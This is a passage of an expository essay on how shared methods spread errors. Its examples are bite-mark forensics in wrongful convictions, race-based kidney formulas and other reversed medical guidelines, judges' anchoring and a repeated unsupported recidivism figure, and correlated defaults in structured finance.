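Courts can take decades to correct errors of this kind. In 1998, a Louisiana jury convicted Jimmie Duncan of murdering Haley Oliveaux, his girlfriend's toddler, and sentenced him to death. Duncan said he had left her in the bath while he washed dishes and found her face down in the water. Supposed bite marks were the only physical evidence tying him to the alleged crime, according to ProPublica's *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* (2026).

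Duncan's case may involve fabricated evidence as well as an invalid method. A video shows Michael West, the dentist who examined Haley's body, grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into her skin, seemingly creating the marks. West has said that he was using a "direct comparison" technique. Webster (2025), in *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis*, reports that West did not testify at the trial because the dentists' board had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks. Another forensic dentist, working from West's evidence, told the jury that the marks matched. The jury never saw the video. If West made the marks with the mould, the second dentist's finding of a match was not evidence that Duncan had bitten Haley.

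Nine other prisoners have gone free after convictions that rested partly on inaccurate evidence from West and Steven Hayne, the pathologist who worked with him. When prosecutors rely on the same few experts, one person's errors can recur in many cases even without shared training.

Judge Alvin Sharp overturned Duncan's conviction in April 2025, and the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld that ruling on 29 June 2026. The court found that the new evidence had undermined both the medical case for murder and the bite-mark evidence. One expert had concluded that Haley drowned by accident.

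Steve Tew, the district attorney, answered that prosecutors didn't need the bite marks to show that Duncan was alone with the child. That is true, but being alone with her doesn't establish that anyone killed her. Tew's office also argued that forensic dentists accepted bite-mark analysis when the jury heard the case, and that some experts still support it. But dentists could agree on a method that wasn't valid.

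Duncan has been out of prison since late 2025, but the Death Penalty Information Center does not yet count him as exonerated because prosecutors may retry him (*Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court’s Vacatur and Factual Innocence Finding*, 2026). They have until June 2027 to decide (Webster and Flynn, *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man*, 2026). By October 2026, Tew was demanding DNA from Duncan and from Haley's mother, who believes Duncan is innocent. Tew was about to leave office, so a successor will probably inherit the case (French, *After Finding a Man on Death Row Innocent*, 2026).

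The Alabama case of Charles McCrory is a plainer example of a bad method. In 1985, a jury convicted McCrory of murdering his wife after a forensic dentist testified that two small marks on her shoulder matched his teeth. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court refuses to hear bite mark case*, the dentist has since fully recanted and now says nobody can positively link such marks to one person.

In *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*, Segura and Smith (2026) report that McCrory's trial lawyer, Larry Grissett, said his own dentist had listened to the testimony in 1985 and found it preposterous. This is weak evidence, because it is a defence lawyer's recollection after four decades, but it suggests that a dentist without the forensic training could see the problem at the time.

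Alabama's courts denied McCrory a new trial despite the recantation, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Justice Sotomayor wrote in a statement on that decision (*Charles C. McCrory v. Alabama*, 2024) that courts have several ways to test forensic evidence before a trial, but that these may fail when scientists reject a method after the conviction.

On 21 September 2026, federal judge Austin Huffaker overturned McCrory's conviction and called bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable". He ordered Alabama to release McCrory unless it moved to retry him within six months. In October, the state's attorney general asked Huffaker to reconsider, and McCrory was still in prison on 28 October.

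## Clinical guidelines and formulas that spread one error to many doctors

Bite-mark and hair examiners relied on methods that nobody had properly tested. Doctors also share methods, but many of theirs rest on large studies, and medical societies write them into guidelines partly to stop doctors from relying on habit. A well-researched rule can still be wrong about some patients, and every doctor who correctly applies it to one of those patients will make the same mistake.

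Suppose a hundred doctors each decide from experience when to send patients to a kidney specialist. Some tend to refer too late and others too early, so a patient whom one doctor overlooks has a fair chance of being referred by another. A professional society then advises all of them to refer anyone whose test result falls below 30. Most of their disagreement disappears, but if 30 is too low for certain patients, all hundred doctors will refer those patients too late, and an audit of whether they followed the guideline would not detect the error.

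### The kidney formula

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In 2009, an American research group published an equation that became standard. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

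estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

If the patient was Black, the laboratory multiplied the result by 1.159. The researchers had found that Black participants in their studies had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other people with the same measured GFR.

For a 54-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the equation gave an estimate of 18. If he was Black, it multiplied that figure by 1.159, giving 20.9. The difference mattered because American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant only when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient reached that threshold only when the figure before multiplication fell to 17.3 (20/1.159), while other patients reached it at 20.

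A kidney specialist told HCPLive (2026) that before 2021, laboratory reports typically gave two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Doctors didn't have to do the calculation themselves, and two who had never met would read the same figure, so a second opinion gave little protection against an error in the formula.

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimates with direct measurements in Black Americans with kidney disease. Among those with a measured GFR between 20 and 25, just above the transplant threshold, the equation overestimated kidney function by an average of 5.1 with the race factor and 1.3 without it. The researchers also followed 1,616 patients whose estimates started at 20 or more. The median time until the estimate fell below 20 was 1.9 years longer with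 the race factor (13.9 years versus 12.0).

One possible reason is that the race factor was supposed to allow partly for differences in muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine. Zelnick and colleagues note that these differences may not exist in people whom kidney disease has made frail.

### The dispute over the replacement

In 2021, the group that developed the original equation published a version that does not use race. It gives the man in the example an estimate of 19.2 whether or not he is Black. The researchers tested several equations on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR. The table shows the median error for each group. A plus sign means the equation made kidneys look healthier than they were.

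| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the race factor | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 |

By this test, the new creatinine equation underestimates Black people's kidney function about as much as the old one overestimated it. It is also less accurate than the old one for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' errors more than doubled. An underestimate can also harm patients, because doctors may diagnose kidney disease in someone who doesn't have it or withhold drugs that are unsafe for failing kidneys.

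This study and that of Zelnick and colleagues tested different people, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the table had a measured GFR below 30, so the figures mostly describe people far from needing a transplant. Zelnick and colleagues' results varied with the severity of the disease. Among patients with a GFR of 40 to 45, the estimate with the race factor was almost exactly right, and the estimate without it was 5.9 too low. Their study is the better guide to transplant decisions, although only 44 of their patients were in the range just above the threshold.

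Later research has not settled the matter. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of people in England with moderate kidney disease, found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate in Black than in white participants. It also found that dropping the race factor from the older equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy in Black people. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies and found that the average error of creatinine equations in Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low.

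Yan and colleagues found the least bias in equations that use cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle. That finding may not hold for the sickest patients. In Zelnick and colleagues' study, an equation based on cystatin C alone overestimated GFR by 5.6 among Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45.

Each of these equations has a shared case error, in the sense used for the appraisers, and a new equation may only change which patients that error affects.

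### Giving patients their time back

OPTN, the network that sets the rules for American transplants, banned formulas that include race from 27 July 2022. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, hospitals could correct Black patients' waiting times from 5 January 2023. To do this, they had to search old records for the first date on which a patient's estimate was above 20 with the race factor but would have been 20 or less without it. The patient's waiting time then started from that date.

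HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 21,119 patients had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting-time credit, or 51,061 years in total. Of these patients, 7,484 received a kidney during the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). When the waiting-time policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for other candidates.

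Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some may never have qualified, because doctors discovered their disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others probably qualified but couldn't prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 got waiting time back, 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed, and nine had died. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, also found differences between hospitals, and told Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients*, that patients with better access to care probably had better access to old test results too.

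### Advice to avoid peanuts

In 1998, the UK Department of Health advised parents with a family history of allergies to keep peanuts from their children until the age of three. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* explains that officials were worried about a rise in peanut allergy. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000, according to *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware*. The theory was that early contact with a food might trigger an allergy to it.

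The theory seems to have been backwards. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* recounts that researchers noticed peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in the UK as in Israel. The two groups had similar ancestry, but their parents fed them very differently as infants. This led to the LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), whose results were published in 2015.

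The trial enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Researchers randomly assigned half to eat peanut regularly and half to avoid it until they were five. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that 17.2% of the children who avoided peanut became allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who ate it. Eating peanut therefore prevented one allergy for every seven infants. Infants who already showed a slight skin reaction to peanut at the start also benefited, with 10.6% becoming allergic if they ate it and 35.3% if they avoided it.

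A paediatrician would have struggled to notice this mistake. Even among these high-risk children, five out of six who avoided peanut did not become allergic, so the advice would usually have seemed to work. When a child did become allergic, that would have looked like further evidence that peanuts were dangerous. A second opinion wouldn't have helped a parent much, because both paediatricians would have known the same official advice.

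The trial shows that avoidance was bad advice for high-risk infants, but it doesn't show how many allergies the guidelines caused. In the United States, peanut allergy rose from an estimated 0.4% of children in 1999 to about 2% in 2010, according to *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*. But allergies were already increasing before the advice, and some parents may not have followed it.

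The British government withdrew its advice in 2009 for lack of evidence that it worked. After LEAP, guidelines in many countries switched to recommending that infants eat peanut early. Koplin, Soriano and Peters (2022), in *Real-World LEAP Implementation*, found signs that many more parents then gave peanut to their infants, but studies of the effect on allergy rates were still under way. Peanut allergy will probably fall less in the whole population than the 80% reduction in the trial, which covered only high-risk infants whose families agreed to take part.

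### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart. Surgery strains the heart, so doctors had proposed since the 1970s that giving patients beta-blockers beforehand might prevent deaths. The idea became an official standard after the DECREASE trials, led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans. His team stopped the first trial early, in 1999, because the drugs seemed to save so many lives.

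By 2001, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had ranked beta-blockers second among practices for preventing deaths after surgery, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how other American organisations then made use of the drugs a measure of hospital quality. This gave doctors a reason to prescribe them even if they had doubts, since leaving them out could make a hospital look careless.

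Investigators later discredited several of the DECREASE trials, partly because they contained fictitious data, but did not examine the 1999 trial. Researchers then combined the nine trials they still trusted, which included 10,529 patients. Patients who started beta-blockers before surgery were 27% more likely to die within about 30 days than those who received a placebo. They were also 73% more likely to have a stroke, but 27% less likely to have a non-fatal heart attack.

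The increase in deaths is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 60%. The American College of Cardiology's commentary on the analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Secure Randomised Controlled Trials of Beta-Blockade to Prevent Perioperative Death* (2014), objects that one trial dominated the result. That trial, POISE, randomised 8,351 patients and gave some of them up to 400 milligrams of metoprolol, probably more than doctors would normally use. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary doses increase deaths by 27%, but it doesn't justify continuing to recommend the drugs, because the remaining trials give no sign that the drugs save lives.

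*Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, estimates that the drugs prevent one heart attack for every 72 patients treated, cause one death for every 214 and cause one stroke for every 352. A surgeon who gave them to 200 patients would expect about three fewer heart attacks and one additional death. No surgeon could distinguish that one death from chance, but the same rate would cause nearly 5,000 deaths among a million patients.

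The advice may have been right for some patients. The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites a study of more than 780,000 patients in which beta-blockers were associated with lower mortality among people at high cardiac risk but with no benefit, and possibly harm, among those at low risk. In the nationwide study of hip-fracture surgery mentioned above, patients on beta-blockers were also more likely to survive. Neither study was randomized, so patients who took the drugs may have differed from the others in ways that affected survival. The American agency's 2013 report took a middle position, that the drugs should not count as a safe practice for all surgical patients.

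### How often doctors reverse accepted practices

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) tried to list all medical reversals in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They define a medical reversal as a practice doctors already use that was no better in a randomised trial than doing less or using an older treatment. They found 396 reversals (13%) among 3,017 trials in three leading journals. Vinay Prasad, a member of the team, had earlier published a list of 146 reversals with other colleagues.

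These counts show that accepted practices in every branch of medicine can turn out to be useless or harmful, but 13% is not medicine's error rate. Nearly half of the trials (1,373) tested new treatments, which can't be reversed. Reversals make up 24% of the remaining trials. That isn't an error rate either, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. They have more reason to test a practice they doubt, and editors of leading journals may prefer surprising results.

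The proportion also depends on the field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied the same approach to cancer journals and found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, or 4%.

Some of the 396 reversals may not be genuine. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of them, but were inconclusive about 109 and did not exist for the other 78. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if they found it in guidelines or in any use outside research, however rare. The list therefore doesn't show how many doctors made each mistake, which we would need to know to judge how strongly their errors were correlated.

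### When a uniform error does more harm

Guidelines have advantages over individual judgment. They reduce noise, as sentencing guidelines did among federal judges, and they can spread a discovery such as the LEAP trial's to doctors who have never read the study. A profession can also correct a guideline for everyone at once. American transplant hospitals all had to stop using race-based formulas on the same day, whereas persuading thousands of doctors to change their own rules of thumb could take decades.

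A uniform error is also easier to repair. Hospitals knew the formula, so they could recalculate each result and work out which patients' referrals the race factor had delayed. If individual doctors had delayed the same number of referrals through poor judgment, nobody could have identified the affected patients from old blood tests.

Whether a guideline reduces harm overall depends partly on how many opinions patients get. Suppose doctors using their own judgment each miss 10% of the patients who need a referral, and their errors are independent. With a guideline, each misses only 5%, but they all miss the same patients. If a patient gets the referral when at least one doctor recommends it, the guideline lowers the share of missed referrals from 10% to 5% for patients who see one doctor, but raises it from 1% to 5% for patients who see two.

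| Doctors each patient sees | Patients missed per 1,000, own judgment | Patients missed per 1,000, guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |

The guideline halves the number of missed patients if everyone sees one doctor, but multiplies it by five if everyone sees two. Overall, the guideline misses fewer patients unless more than 56% of them get a second opinion. Most people probably don't get one for most decisions, which favours guidelines. The comparison also makes individual judgment look better than it is, because it treats all cases as equally hard.

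A guideline's formula gives better numerical estimates than a group of specialists if its shared error is smaller than the error that remains after averaging their individual estimates. Suppose specialists who estimated GFR without a formula made independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 and no bias. Their expected squared error would be 64 for one specialist, 32 for the average of two and 21 for the average of three. A formula that always overestimates by 5.1 has a squared error of 26, so it is more accurate than the average of two specialists but less accurate than the average of three.

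Repeated appointments, like a second opinion, can give doctors a chance to correct a mistake. A doctor who misjudges a slowly worsening disease one year may get it right the next. But an error in a formula recurs at every appointment, which is how the race factor could delay patients for years.

The harm also depends on who bears the error. If the kidney formula had overestimated everyone's GFR by 16%, all patients would have joined the waiting list later, but most would have kept roughly the same place in it. The race factor did more damage because it moved one group back relative to everyone else competing for scarce kidneys. Random errors of the same size would have delayed some Black patients and helped others.

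A uniform error is most dangerous when its harm is too rare or too slow for individual doctors to notice, as with the deaths from beta-blockers. If every doctor follows the same rule, researchers have no untreated patients to compare with unless they run a trial or look at a country where practice differs.

### Doctors who don't follow the rule

Guidelines rarely produce perfectly correlated errors, because doctors and patients follow them unevenly. Suppose a guideline makes doctors who follow it wrong about a certain 5% of patients, while doctors who use their own judgment are each wrong about 5% independently. If each doctor follows the guideline for the same share of patients, chosen independently at random, the correlation between two doctors' errors is the square of that share, because the guideline causes a common mistake only when both doctors follow it.

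| Proportion of patients for whom each doctor follows the guideline | Error correlation | Chance that a second doctor repeats the first one's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.49 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 0% | 0 | 5% |

So even moderate non-compliance restores much of the value of a second opinion. But it also deprives patients of good advice when the guideline is right. It can also prolong a bad practice, since Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that doctors abandon reversed practices slowly and with resistance. For a while after a reversal, some doctors follow the old rule and others the new one, so their errors are less correlated than before.

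Differences between countries also limit how far one error spreads. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 kidney equation without the race factor. A European laboratory that follows that advice would give the man in the example an estimate of 18, while an American one using the 2021 equation would give 19.2.

How closely doctors follow a rule depends a good deal on how it reaches them. Peanut advice passed from officials to paediatricians to parents, any of whom could ignore it. A surgical team could decide against beta-blockers, though this could lower the hospital's quality score. The kidney formula was the hardest to depart from, because the laboratory had applied it before the doctor saw the result. Some American hospitals dropped the formula's race factor before 2021, but each had to do so for all its doctors at once.

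## Judges' shared shortcuts and repeated factual mistakes

Researchers could show that the kidney formula was wrong because they could measure kidney function directly. Most legal answers cannot be checked this way. If two judges award an injured man different sums, no test can establish what his injuries were worth, so nobody can calculate the correlation between the judges' errors.

In *Misjudging*, Guthrie (2007) argues that the legal system rests on the assumption that judges err rarely and at random. Researchers can test this assumption in two ways without knowing how a case should have ended. They can tell judges something the law requires them to ignore and see whether the judges' decisions change. They can also look for judgments that rely on a factual claim and check whether the claim is true.

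### Numbers that judges should ignore

When people estimate a quantity, they tend to stay too close to the first number they saw, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie illustrate it by asking whether the average law review article contains more or fewer than 11,432,839 words, and how many it does contain. The number is absurdly high, but it is still likely to raise people's guesses.

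In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for anchoring and four other biases. In the anchoring test, the judges read about an electrician who lost the use of his legs after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. One group of 66 judges said how much compensation they would award. Another 50 first ruled on a request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear that kind of suit. All but two rejected the request, since the man had obviously lost far more. Yet this group's average award was $882,000, 29% less than the first group's average of $1,249,000.

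Nobody knows the right award, but both groups had the same facts about the injuries, so at least one average must be wrong by about $184,000 (half the gap) or more.

The same team later tested the effect of a high number. A teacher had lost his right arm in an accident, and 37 judges learned that he had wanted "a significant monetary payment" at a failed settlement conference. Another 38 learned that he had demanded $10 million. Judges are not supposed to consider settlement talks, but the average award was $808,000 in the first group and $2,210,000 in the second. The median rose much less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so the demand affected some judges far more than others. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* covers anchoring studies with 1,090 judges from the United States, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

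These experiments found noise as well as shared error. Among the judges who never saw the $75,000 figure, the middle half of the awards ranged from $500,000 to $1,925,000.

### Questions with a right answer

All five biases affected the magistrate judges, but the judges were somewhat less prone than other people to two. One was framing, in which people choose differently depending on how someone describes the options. The other was the inverse fallacy, in which people confuse the chance of an accident given negligence with the chance of negligence given an accident.

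In the test of the inverse fallacy, judges estimated how likely it was that carelessness had caused an accident. A barrel falls while workers are hoisting it into a warehouse, and injures a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and 90% of those break loose, compared with 1% of the others. Out of a million barrels, 900 carelessly secured ones and 9,990 properly secured ones would fall, so the correct answer is 900/10,890, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%, but roughly as many chose 76–100%. The judges still did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom had solved a nearly identical medical problem.

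In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) found much closer agreement on a wrong answer when they gave Florida trial judges three short puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten. Of the 252 judges who answered all three puzzles, 181 got this one wrong, and 175 of those said ten cents. Two judges picked at random from the 181 would have had at least a 93% chance of giving the same answer. The judges who said ten cents expected 91% of their colleagues to get the puzzle right, while those who answered correctly expected only 65% to.

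Legal training probably didn't cause this mistake, since the judges' scores fell between those of students at Michigan and Harvard. Experience on the bench made no difference either, perhaps because judges, like forensic examiners, seldom find out about their errors. *Blinking on the Bench* notes that many cases settle before an appeal court rules, and other appeals take years. The puzzles are weaker evidence than the damages experiments of how judges decide real cases, because judges presumably take more care over a case than over a puzzle at a conference.

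### The 80% figure

In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled against Robert Lile, a Kansas prisoner who faced losing privileges because he refused to list his past sexual conduct, including possible crimes, for a treatment programme. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the nine justices, cited an estimate that as many as 80% of untreated sex offenders reoffend, and called the risk "frightening and high". He repeated the phrase a year later in *Smith v. Doe*, this time for a majority. That decision let Alaska put people on a public register of sex offenders even if they were convicted before the registration law was passed.

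In *Frightening and High*, Ellman and Ellman (2015) traced the figure to its origin. Kennedy cited a 1988 handbook for people who treat sex offenders in prison, which he probably found through the federal government's brief in the case. The handbook relied on a single 1986 article in the popular magazine *Psychology Today*, which gave the 80% figure in one sentence, with no source. One of the article's authors was a counsellor who ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison. The article contrasted the 80% with a lower rate, also unsupported, for men who completed the programme.

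Measured rates are much lower. Ellman and Ellman rely mainly on an analysis by Karl Hanson and colleagues of 21 studies covering 7,740 released sex offenders. Nearly 20% of the high-risk offenders had a new sex offence on record within five years, and 32% within 15 years. For low-risk offenders, the figures were about 2.5% and 5%. The overall five-year rate, weighted by the size of each group, was roughly 10%.

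In a separate study of people released in Ontario, 3.7% of sex offenders and 3.2% of people whose earlier crimes were not sexual committed a sex offence within about four and a half years. The difference was not statistically significant.

These figures include only offences that led to a charge or conviction, so the true rates must be higher. But if 80% were right even for the high-risk group, three in five of the men who reoffended would have had to avoid any charge for 15 years. The lack of treatment doesn't explain the gap either. Ellman and Ellman cite a review which found that treatment made little or no difference, partly because untreated offenders already had low rates.

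### How precedent copies a premise

Anchoring can lead judges who have never met to make similar errors, and precedent also makes judges rely directly on one another. American lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's legal rules. In *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, Bradley and Grove (2025) suggest that this may matter even more than whether the Court follows its own past decisions, because lower courts handle almost all federal cases. In *Judging by Heuristic*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2002) doubt that the public is realistic in expecting judges to keep their systematic errors out of the law.

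Lower courts copy factual claims as well as legal rules. *Factual Precedents* (Larsen 2013) describes courts that cite the Supreme Court as proof of facts, for example that carpal tunnel syndrome often clears up without surgery, when they could have relied on evidence from their own cases. Larsen objects that the Court is not equipped to investigate facts, that facts change, and that the justices may not have considered a passing remark carefully.

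Ellman and Ellman found the phrase "frightening and high" in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases. Iowa's supreme court wrote that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but cited only *Smith*. In Kansas, a 25-year-old man challenged a sentence of lifetime supervision for consensual sex with a 15-year-old. A prison psychologist testified that he was unlikely to reoffend, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, quoting *Smith* on the risk posed by sex offenders in general. These opinions repeat a claim from a single magazine sentence, so they are not separate confirmations of it.

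The claim eventually returned to the Supreme Court when a lawyer defending North Carolina's ban on sex offenders using social media told the justices that their own court had recognised the high rate of reoffending, according to fji.law's *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court’s Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders*, a repost of Adam Liptak's 2017 *New York Times* column.

Judges disagree about whether they may question such claims. In a dispute over whether voter photo ID laws increase confidence in elections, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that lower courts must accept the Supreme Court's factual findings. His colleague Richard Posner replied that this creates a "fact-free cocoon". Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, quotes Posner asking whether lower judges do the Court a favour by repeating its mistakes in their own decisions.

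Judges seem most tempted to copy from one another when they have to answer questions outside their training. For example, the Supreme Court now requires lower courts to judge gun laws by American history and tradition. Larsen (2026), in *Is History Precedent?*, finds that overwhelmed judges often adopt historical claims from the opinions of other judges, who aren't historians either.

### When uniformity is the point

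Judges have good reasons to follow precedent, because for many legal questions a settled answer is more useful than several independent ones. If every judge interpreted a statute separately, two people who did the same thing could receive different penalties, and nobody could rely on the law when making plans. Suppose a court decides that an ambiguous deadline for filing a claim means 30 days. Other judges who apply that deadline are not all making the same mistake, even if 40 days would have been an equally good reading.

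Shared rules may also protect judges from shared biases. In one of the 2001 experiments, judges read about an appeal and said which of three outcomes had been most likely. Their answers depended heavily on the outcome researchers said had occurred. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the original decision, 82% said they would have predicted that outcome, compared with 40% and 28% in the other two groups.

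But judges resisted this hindsight bias when they had to decide whether a police officer had sufficient grounds to search a car. Of those who decided before any search, 24% approved a warrant. Of those who knew that the officer had found drugs and a murder weapon, 28% ruled the search lawful, a difference that could be due to chance. *Blinking on the Bench* suggests that the detailed rules on searches made judges think more carefully. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the same researchers write that well-designed sentencing guidelines can also limit anchoring on irrelevant numbers, though they may create other problems.

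This defence of common rules doesn't extend to false statements of fact. Lower courts had to accept the ruling in *Smith* that registration is not a punishment, but they could have done so without repeating a claim about reoffending. Larsen proposes that a factual statement by the Supreme Court should normally carry no authority of its own, unless the Court says it is part of the legal rule.

A false premise doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. In *Smith*, the Court asked whether Alaska's legislature could reasonably have concluded that sex offenders were dangerous, which is easier to show than that they were. The justices might have upheld the register even with accurate figures. Many of the 91 later opinions may also have reached the same result, so that number shows how far the claim spread but not how many cases courts decided wrongly.

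Some courts have since examined the risk more closely. In 2014, Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down automatic 25-year registration for juveniles, noting that only 2–7% of them reoffend. But it contrasted them with adults, who it said were highly likely to reoffend. Ellman and Ellman point out that low- and moderate-risk adults, about three-quarters of Hanson's sample, had five-year reoffense rates in the same range as the juveniles.

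### What an appeal adds

An appeal gives the losing side a second opinion, usually from three judges. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) called the idea that adding judges improves decisions a widely shared but "naive belief". Levmore, in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, argues that most appeals should start with only one new judge. If that judge wanted to reverse the decision, a second would join, and the majority of the three, including the trial judge, would prevail. Levmore reasons that the trial judge's opinion is also worth something, and that a judge who breaks a tie is no more likely to be right than the first one was.

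A simple model supports the proposal. Suppose every judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent.

| | Three new judges | Levmore's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A correct trial decision survives | 78% | 91% |
| A wrong trial decision is reversed | 78% | 49% |
| The final decision is right | 78% | 78% |
| Average number of appeal judges needed | 3 | 1.4 |

Levmore's procedure is just as accurate overall and needs less than half as many appeal judges, but it corrects fewer of the trial judge's mistakes. If a case depends on a false premise that every judge accepts, neither procedure corrects the mistake.

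Adding judges can increase the effect of a shared bias. In another experiment that Guthrie describes, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges heard a recording in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Of the 24 who ruled the recording confidential, and so had to ignore it, 71% decided against him, compared with 44% of the judges who did not know about it. If three such judges voted separately and the majority decided, he would lose 79% of the time with the recording and 42% without it. The gap would grow from 27 percentage points to about 38.

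This example has two weaknesses. Judges who chose to exclude the recording may differ from the rest. The recording was also evidence against the consultant's claim, so ignoring it would not necessarily have made the verdict more accurate.

Majority voting can also reduce the effect of a bias that influences only a few judges. In an Ohio experiment, none of the judges in one group held a manufacturer liable for an exploding petrol container, but 25% of those who learned about a recall letter they had to disregard did. If three such judges voted separately, a majority would find the manufacturer liable only 16% of the time. Separate voting therefore reduces an improper influence if most judges resist it, but increases it if most give in. Real panels discuss their cases, so one careful judge could warn the others.

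Some reformers want panels to include judges appointed by both political parties. The idea, as Eric Posner explains in *Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter*, is that a judge with a different perspective can moderate the other two even when those two have the votes to win. Mixed panels could reduce errors that follow party lines, but probably not errors from mental shortcuts that both sides share. Among the Florida judges, Democrats averaged 1.16 correct answers out of three and Republicans 1.24, a difference that chance could easily explain.

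Courts can also give a second opinion on legislation, a justification for judicial review that *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* analyses. That opinion is less useful when judges and lawmakers rely on the same source. In 2006, California voters considered a law restricting where sex offenders could live. Its preamble, citing a Justice Department report, described them as the criminals "least likely to be cured" and most likely to reoffend. Ellman and Ellman found that the report was a collection of conference speeches, and that the words came from a Texas politician who had introduced them as something she liked to say. In 2015, California's supreme court quoted the same words in an opinion on the law and also attributed them to the Justice Department.

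## Common models and herding in finance and economic forecasting

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many credit ratings depended on a poorly supported estimate of how strongly mortgage investments would tend to fail together. Analysts at the rating agencies made correlated errors in estimating this. Investors trusted the ratings, much as American judges repeated a magazine's unsupported figure because they trusted the court that had quoted it.

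### How a safe investment can depend on correlation

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates this with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The bank sells two $1 tranches backed by the pair. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do.

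Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche backed by them fails only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche fails 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. For correlations in between, the chance that it fails is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two defaults.

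| Default correlation | Junior tranche fails | Senior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A hospital that has two nurses check a dose is like the owner of the senior tranche, because each is harmed only when two things fail at once.

Coval and colleagues also simulated a more realistic pool of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. The senior tranche, which was 88% of the pool, lost money only if the pool lost more than 12% of its value. At a correlation of 0.2, the tranche earned the top rating, AAA. Its rating fell to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, at 0.6 and to junk at 0.8.

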